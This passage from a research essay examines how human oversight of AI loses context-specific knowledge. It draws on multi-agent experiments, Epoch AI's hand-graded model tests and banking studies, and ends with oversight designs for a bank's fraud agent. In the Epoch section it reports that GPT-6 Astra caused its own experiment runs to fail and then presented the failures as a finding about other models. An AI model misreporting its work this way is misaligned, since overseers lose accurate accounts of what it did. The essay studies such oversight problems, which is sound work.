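For GPT-4.1, most of the loss happened before the summary. The agents could use the facts but did not volunteer them, and they agreed early on the option that the shared facts supported. Gemini's agents gained much more from the secretary, so a good summary can help some models. Asking, but not forcing, agents to share everything they knew raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 47 percent on three tasks.

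A group of agents that settles on an answer too early will send up a short, unanimous report. An overseer could take the agreement as strong evidence, when the agents may only have repeated the same shared facts to each other. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not test how people read such reports.

Adding agents did not solve the problem. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than 1 point in groups of seven. The decline from three to seven agents was uneven, and the researchers had only a handful of tasks for most group sizes.

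The tests exaggerate how often such failures would occur in practice. Researchers write hidden-profile tasks so that the shared facts mislead, and Li and colleagues kept automatically generated tasks only if agents nearly always failed them before discussion. In ordinary work, shared facts often support the right answer. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. However, *Consilience* (August 2026) still describes existing methods for groups of agents as only partial solutions.

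#### What repeated summaries drop

A report may pass through several agents before a person reads it. If each summary independently kept 80 percent of the important facts, about half would remain after three summaries (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Real summaries don't drop facts at random, and the loss would matter most if summaries tended to drop doubts and exceptions.

The evidence on this is indirect. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly fed language models' output back into language models, mostly by having them translate a text from one language to another. Distortion built up along the chain, and it built up faster with more languages and models. Stricter prompts and less random output reduced it. Summaries would probably lose more than translations, because a summarizer has to leave things out while a translator tries to keep everything. The translation experiments don't measure how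 much more would be lost, or which facts would be lost first.

In the secretary experiment, by contrast, both models did better when an agent repeated what the others had disclosed. A summary is a reminder for colleagues who still have the full conversation, but it is riskier when the next reader gets only the summary.

### Benchmark scores and the judgment of staff

Developers and customers also rely on benchmark scores, which reduce a model's ability to one number. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 the group compared models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles.

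*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of tests in which staff graded the models' work by hand against a rubric of what they would expect from a human colleague. The best two models each met 65 percent of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgment. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for other models to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

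In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors to both. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

We would expect this if experienced staff notice things that benchmarks miss. It is hard to score automatically whether a finding is worth reporting or a chart is clear to Epoch's readers. A manager who relied on the index alone could have given tasks to a model whose work Epoch's staff would have sent back.

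But the shortfall could have causes other than soft information. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often compare new models with older ones rather than with people. A top score then shows only that a model is better than its rivals, not that it is good enough for a job. A single index can also hide differences that other scores show. For the earlier models, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, while Astra set a record in mathematics. A model could therefore owe a high overall score to skills that Epoch's work rarely needs, in which case the index would be giving the wrong weights to hard information.

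The comparison is also small. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks, so two or three unusual ones could change a model's average considerably. In that round, the two models that led on the hand-graded work were also close on the index, so the index was a fair guide to how those two compared. Results can also depend on the kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they considered it bad at software engineering.

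Even the hand-graded score is hardened information, because staff had to write down what they expected before they could count how many requirements a model met. Epoch could test how much its staff's experience contributes by asking equally skilled outsiders to grade the same work with the same rubric. If the outsiders gave the same scores, the rubric would have captured what mattered. If they accepted work that the staff rejected, the staff would probably be using knowledge that the rubric leaves out.

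### Where the loss is systematic

A pipeline loses information systematically if its design removes the same kind of information each time, no matter how carefully people work. The evidence for such loss varies considerably from step to step.

| Step | Is the loss systematic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking annotators | Yes, for reasons, if the form asks only for a choice | How much annotators know beyond the text is unmeasured |
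| Storing their answers | No | It depends on the dataset, and some now keep individual scores, strength and reasons |
| Combining labels into one score | Yes, for differences between people | The limits are proven, but the resulting ranking may still be right |
| Passing facts between agents | Yes, in hidden-profile tests | The failure recurs across models, but its frequency in ordinary work is unknown |
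| Acting on a judgment | Not established | OpenAI's account covers one release |

Almost all of this evidence concerns hard information. An annotator's income, the instruction she followed and the water level under a bridge can each be stated in a sentence that a stranger would understand. The clearest example of soft information comes from OpenAI's testers, but that is a single case. A pipeline that drops such simple facts would probably also drop impressions that are harder to express, but researchers have yet to measure this.

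## Oversight designs that keep and use what people know

When a loan officer knows something about a borrower that head office does not, head office can decide without that knowledge, ask the officer for a report, or let the officer decide. Crawford and Sobel's model covers reports, and in 2002 the economist Wouter Dessein used it to study when delegation would be better. In the earlier example, the best decision is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the officer always wants 0.1 more. The bank's loss here is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the best one.

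If head office ignores the officer, it should choose 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it asks for a report, it learns only whether the number is below or above 0.3, as before. The average loss within a range of length L is L²/12, so the overall loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. If the officer decides, the result is always 0.1 too high and the loss is 0.1², or 0.010.

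Delegation leads to a smaller loss than a report whenever the officer's bias is below 0.25. Above that, the officer cannot credibly report anything, but delegation is still better than ignoring the officer until the bias reaches about 0.29.

All of this assumes that the officer knows the best number exactly. If the officer's estimate contains random errors, they add to the cost of delegation:

loss = bias² + variance of the officer's errors

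The table shows what happens if the officer's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The officer doesn't allow for these errors, and head office responds to reports as before. The last column lets the officer choose any number up to 0.9. (For simplicity, decisions may fall outside the range from 0 to 1.)

| Officer's error | Ignore the officer | Ask for a report | Delegate | Delegate with a cap of 0.9 |
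|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 either way | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| 0.3 either way | 0.083 | 0.076 | 0.100 | 0.071 |

Errors of 0.3 turn full delegation from nearly the best choice into the worst. Errors do less harm with a report because they matter only when they move the estimate across the 0.3 threshold. The cap barely helps an officer who makes no mistakes, but it prevents many of the worst decisions by an officer who makes them.

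### Authority within limits

The calculation treats the officer's knowledge as fixed, although people may learn more when they have the authority to use it. Liberti (2003), in *Initiative, Incentives and Soft Information*, tested this at a foreign bank in Argentina. In September 2000 the bank's corporate division gave some officers with large clients full responsibility for their accounts. These officers no longer reported to a unit head, but their pay arrangements stayed the same. Other officers kept a unit head, who now also handled clients and had less time to supervise. One unit did not change and served as the comparison group.

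Liberti measured effort using surveys in which clients rated their officer from 1 to 7 and the number of complaints the bank received. Officers with more authority spent more time with clients, who rated their effort more highly and complained less. Sales of additional products to existing clients rose by 14 to 16 percent.

Officers might have had more time for clients because they wrote fewer reports for their superiors, so Liberti looked at how they priced loans. Officers with full authority relied more on soft information, relative to hard information, than those with partial authority. The later journal version, *Initiative, Incentives, and Soft Information*, reaches the same conclusion.

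The sample was small, with 26 officers in 1999 and 24 in 2001, and the bank did not randomly choose which officers received full authority. Clients can also misjudge effort. Liberti points out that an officer could earn a good rating through golf and long lunches, though the bank's profitability also improved.

A company could give the overseers of an AI agent similar authority over decisions that are easy to reverse. An overseer might be free to pause the agent or change a small payment, but need a second person's approval to make a large one. The adjustable credit limit in Costello and colleagues' experiment is an example from lending. The main drawback is that an overseer can use the same freedom to favour friends or take bribes. In the Indian bank, an extra layer of management did less harm where bribery was common.

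Giving a person the final say can have benefits unrelated to private information. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank that sent customers investment advice either from an AI system alone or from the system and a human banker together. Giving the banker the final say did not make the advice worse. Customers were more likely to follow the joint advice, especially on riskier decisions, and in this setting they ended up better off.

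### Signing the assessment

In 2002 and 2003, after China joined the World Trade Organization and expected more foreign competition, many Chinese banks made individual officers answerable for their work. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015) studied one of these banks, a large state-owned one, in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*. Before the reform, a group of officers produced each borrower's credit rating, from 1 for the riskiest to 8 for the safest. Afterwards, one officer signed the rating and could be liable if an inaccurate or biased rating resulted in a bad loan. A committee still approved the loan, and at least one of its members had no earlier involvement.

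Qian and colleagues compared 3,665 loans from before the reform with 33,996 from after it. The ratings became better predictors of default, and the bank gave them more weight when it set interest rates. Before the reform, officers almost never gave the two lowest ratings. Firms that had defaulted in the previous year received slightly higher ratings than similar firms that had not, although that estimate is imprecise. After the reform, firms with a recent default received clearly lower ratings than similar firms without one.

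Officers were therefore making better use of hard information, which may account for much of the improvement. But Qian and colleagues found that the ratings also had more influence on interest rates after the reform among borrowers with similar accounts, so officers may have been adding information that the accounts did not show. The reform affected the whole bank at once, during a lending boom, so it is hard to rule out other causes. Its effects were stronger in coastal provinces, where bank officials said it had made more difference, which suggests that the reform mattered.

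The ratings also worked better when the officer and the branch president who chaired the committee had worked together longer. The average pair had been in the same branch for only 1.7 years. Qian and colleagues controlled for both people's experience and for the officer's past results, but the pairs were not randomly assigned. If the relationship is causal, AI oversight might be improved simply by having the people who write assessments work regularly with the people who act on them.

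A company could also ask each reviewer of an AI system to sign a written assessment and later compare it with what happened. The danger is that reviewers become too cautious. Qian and colleagues note that officers who fear blame may avoid giving high ratings, even to safe borrowers. Similarly, an overseer who is blamed for every harmful action they allow, but never for a useful one they block, has a reason to block too much. Accountability can also make the work more mentally demanding, which is how Chen and colleagues explain the mixed results of the Chinese online lender's new evaluation policy.

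### Rotation and bad news

People may hide what they know if it makes their own earlier decisions look bad. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008; final version 2010) found this at a multinational bank in Argentina. The bank's officers recommended how much to lend to small and medium-sized firms, then rated the same firms' risk every month. Reporting that a firm was in trouble would show an officer's skill at spotting problems, but would also cast doubt on the officer's original recommendation.

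The bank's policy recommended that an officer handle a firm for no more than three years. Firms reached that limit on different dates, so Hertzberg and colleagues could see how ratings changed as a handover approached. They used other banks' ratings of the same firms to account for changes in the firms themselves.

Officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative over the first two years. At the end of the second year, firms that officers rated 2 defaulted no more often than firms they rated 1, the safest grade, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, the difference was 28 percentage points. Ratings that the bank's software calculated from hard information showed no such pattern.

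Ratings became more accurate even when the officer ended up keeping the firm, so the threat of a successor was enough. Hertzberg and colleagues attribute this to officers' concern for their careers. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15 percent fewer firms. If a successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. The successor suffered no harm from reporting it within six months of taking over, since someone else had made the original loan. Rotation had no effect on the ratings of the oldest quarter of officers, who presumably had less need to prove themselves.

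*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) found that rotation had the opposite effect on crop loans at a state-owned Indian bank. The bank moved its officers to another branch after about three years. Farmers repaid these loans in a single payment after 12 months, so an officer in the final year knew that a successor would be in charge when the money was due. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10 percent more likely to default than earlier loans. The increase was 18 percent for loans made in the last three months and 22 percent for those made in the last month.

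Part of this could come from the loss of a relationship when the officer left, as in Drexler and Schoar's research. But loans that officers expected to hand over also did worse when the handover never took place, so Bhowal and colleagues think departing officers screened applicants less carefully. The farmers had no accounts or tax records, so when one defaulted, the bank could not tell whether the first officer had chosen badly or the second had followed up poorly.

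The bank did have one kind of hard information, its own record of past defaults. Officers near the end of their term became less likely to lend to farmers with a recorded default, which a successor could easily have found. Both studies therefore fit the view that rotation discourages people from hiding facts a successor could prove, but also gives them less reason to gather facts nobody could prove. The banks differed in many other ways, so this explanation is still tentative.

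A team that recommends deploying an AI agent and then monitors it has the same two roles as the Argentine officers. A company could announce in advance that another team will take over the monitoring on a set date. If the company keeps complete logs, the new team could check most of what the old team reported about the agent, but not what the old team had learned about customers from conversations. A company that depends on such knowledge would need the two teams to work side by side for a while.

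### When to show the score

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports an experiment at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. Few of its borrowers have audited accounts, so a loan officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. The officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then decide on the loan as a committee. If they cannot agree, they send the application to a regional manager or ask the officer to collect more information, both of which are expensive.

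The bank had developed a credit score from information its officers already gathered, including their impressions of how well organised a business was. Over four months in eight branches, Paravisini and Schoar randomly divided 1,421 applications into three groups. The committee saw no score for the first group and saw the score at the start for the second. For the third group, it made a provisional decision, knowing it would see the score immediately afterwards.

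Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11 percent of applications. The score reduced this by 4.6 percentage points, or 42 percent. The committees also spent 0.76 minutes longer on each application, an increase of 16 percent, mostly on the difficult ones. (Liberti and Petersen's survey describes a trial of this kind as saving time on each file, which does not match these figures.)

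Three-quarters of the improvement in the provisional-decision group came before the committee had seen the score, so most of it was not due to new information. Paravisini and Schoar suggest that members were more willing either to commit themselves or to say what they knew when a score would soon support or contradict them, but they can't tell which. In a less certain comparison with similar branches, defaults fell by 1.2 percentage points while the experiment ran, so committees do not seem to have ignored soft information in favour of the score.

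An organisation could copy this by asking overseers to record a judgment before they see an AI system's recommendation. This would also keep their opinion independent. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters made more of the same mistakes as the AI after seeing its answers. Independent effort may matter more as systems improve. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which better AI reduces reviewers' effort so much that the combined result can get worse, and tests it with 181 professional recruiters.

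But judging first takes time, and people may be reluctant to change what they have written. The Colombian committees almost never changed a provisional decision after seeing the score. This did little harm because the score contained only information they could find in the file. If an AI system has read things the overseer has not, an overseer who is just as reluctant to change a decision would ignore useful information.

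### Helping people disagree at the right time

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The experiment varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether the algorithm showed the main reasons for its recommendation. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* inaccurately presents the experiment as one that encouraged loan officers to question AI recommendations.

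People and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone. Lu told ASU News that following the algorithm was usually right and that the gains came from a small number of corrections. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons did not disagree with it much more often, but their overrides were more likely to be right. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

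Evaluators were most likely to disagree with the algorithm, and to be right, when its reasons seemed to contradict its recommendation. For example, it might recommend rejecting an applicant and list a steady income and a clean payment record as the main reasons. Anyone who reads the screen carefully can notice this without knowing the borrower. The experiment therefore supports giving overseers the system's reasons, but it is weaker evidence about whether they will use private information well.

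In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) report a related field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made the best decisions when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. Lu and Zhang attribute the gains to evaluators rethinking their cases. This suggests that overseers need enough time to rethink, since an explanation is of little use to someone who must approve an action every few seconds.

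### Telling overseers what the model cannot see

An overseer also needs to know which facts the system already has. In earlier field studies that Holstein and colleagues describe, teachers compared an AI system's recommendations with their pupils' body language and what the pupils said about their difficulties, and sometimes concluded that a recommendation did not apply. They could do this because it was fairly obvious that the software had no information about the pupils' facial expressions.

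It is harder for an overseer to tell what an agent has found in a customer's mail and files. An interface could list the sources the agent used and the ones it could not open, so that an overseer with access to the unopened ones would know where to look. In Holstein and colleagues' house-price experiment, reminders about missing facts changed how people used the model without making them more accurate. Such a list may therefore mainly help in deciding who should review the case.

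### Sending people the right cases

In many experiments, giving an algorithm's advice to people who could also see the case has produced disappointing results. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles, only 16 of which found that people with advice did better than both people alone and the algorithm alone. They argue that designers usually train an algorithm as if its recommendations would take effect directly, when they should also model how people will respond.

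Suppose a manager decides two equally common kinds of case. The manager is right 90 percent of the time on the first kind and 50 percent on the second. The algorithm is right 80 percent of the time on the first kind and 70 percent on the second. If the manager always follows the algorithm, 75 percent of decisions are right. If the algorithm makes no recommendation on the first kind and the manager follows its advice on the second, 80 percent are right.

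In the model, an algorithm can recommend yes, recommend no or make no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess tested several algorithms in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best one was designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice only when they were uncertain. Participants who used it did better than both people without help and any of the algorithms alone. In a November 2026 version of the paper, McLaughlin and Spiess also show how to train such an algorithm from data on where people make mistakes.

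The same reasoning applies to choosing which cases people should review. An organisation could use a test like Alur and colleagues' to find where its experts have information that is not in the record, then send them those cases when the decision is close. Someone would have to know who has met which customer, and many companies do not store that information. No experiment has yet tested whether sending cases to the people with private information works better than sending them to whoever is free.

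### Storing reasons and checking results

An override stored as a yes or a no leaves out the overseer's reasons, just as a preference label does. A useful note would record what the overseer knew, how they knew it and whether anyone else could confirm it. Developers may use overrides to retrain the system, so Liberti and Petersen's point about decisions that feed into later ones applies here too.

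To learn whether an override was right, the organisation has to check the outcome as well as the overseer's reason, and it needs many cases before it can judge one person. Suppose an overseer has made 50 overrides and 30 were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in ten. If 300 out of 500 were right, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. Few overseers will make 500 overrides of a similar kind, so it may be more practical to compare types of reason across many overseers. Chen and colleagues did this and found that officers' explanations of a lawsuit were associated with better loans.

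When an overseer blocks an action, there is no outcome to check. If a mistake would do little harm, the organisation could let a random share of blocked actions go ahead and see what happens. For dangerous actions, it would have to use a simulation or ask a second expert, and a simulation built from the record will leave out whatever only the overseer knew.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match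 before anyone acts on it.

The article doesn't require overseers to know anything beyond the record. Article 26 requires companies that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a well-trained person in a distant office could meet that requirement without having dealt with anyone the system affects. One could read the duty to explain a system's limits as including a list of the information it lacks, though this is not in the article's text.

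The Act was originally going to apply these rules from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Annex III includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud.

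### An agent that wants to close an account

Suppose a bank's AI agent looks for signs of fraud and proposes to close a baker's account because her cash deposits have tripled. Sonia, who works at the local branch, knows that the baker took over two market stalls in the spring. She has also dealt with the baker for 12 years and trusts her.

The agent puts the chance of fraud at 30 percent. Closing an honest customer's account costs the bank €5,000, and keeping a fraudulent one open costs €20,000. Given what the agent can read, the expected cost is 0.7 × €5,000 = €3,500 if the bank closes the account and 0.3 × €20,000 = €6,000 if it does not, so the agent is right to propose closure.

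How much Sonia's objection should change this depends on how often she would object if the customer were guilty. In both cases in the table, she objects to 80 percent of mistaken closures. In one case she also objects to 20 percent of justified closures, and in the other, perhaps out of friendship, she objects to 60 percent of them. In the last column, the bank blocks large transfers for two weeks while it investigates. This costs €2,000 if the customer is a fraudster and nothing if she is honest, and the investigation always finds the truth.

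| Justified closures that Sonia objects to | Chance of fraud after she objects | Cost of closing | Cost of keeping open | Cost of a two-week check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | €4,500 | €1,900 | €190 |
| 60% | 24% | €3,800 | €4,900 | €490 |

If the bank must choose immediately, it should follow the more selective Sonia and overrule the other one. But if Sonia is new, the bank might have no record to show which one she is. If the bank can run a short check instead, it can act on the objection in both cases without knowing in advance how reliable she is. Real checks take staff time and sometimes fail, but these problems would have to be large to outweigh the savings here.

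The bank could therefore let Sonia delay a closure on her own authority but not cancel it. Before showing her the proposal, it would ask what she knows about the customer and what she expects the account to look like. It would then show her the agent's reasons and the records the agent used. Sonia could see at once that the market stalls were missing from the records.

Sonia would sign a note about the stalls and say where to find the permit. A colleague who does not know the baker would confirm the note, and the permit would go into the record, where the agent could read it before flagging the account again. Sonia would also record her trust in the baker, which a reader could not verify. The value of that part of the note to the bank would depend on how her earlier objections had turned out and on whether her successor had met the baker before Sonia left.
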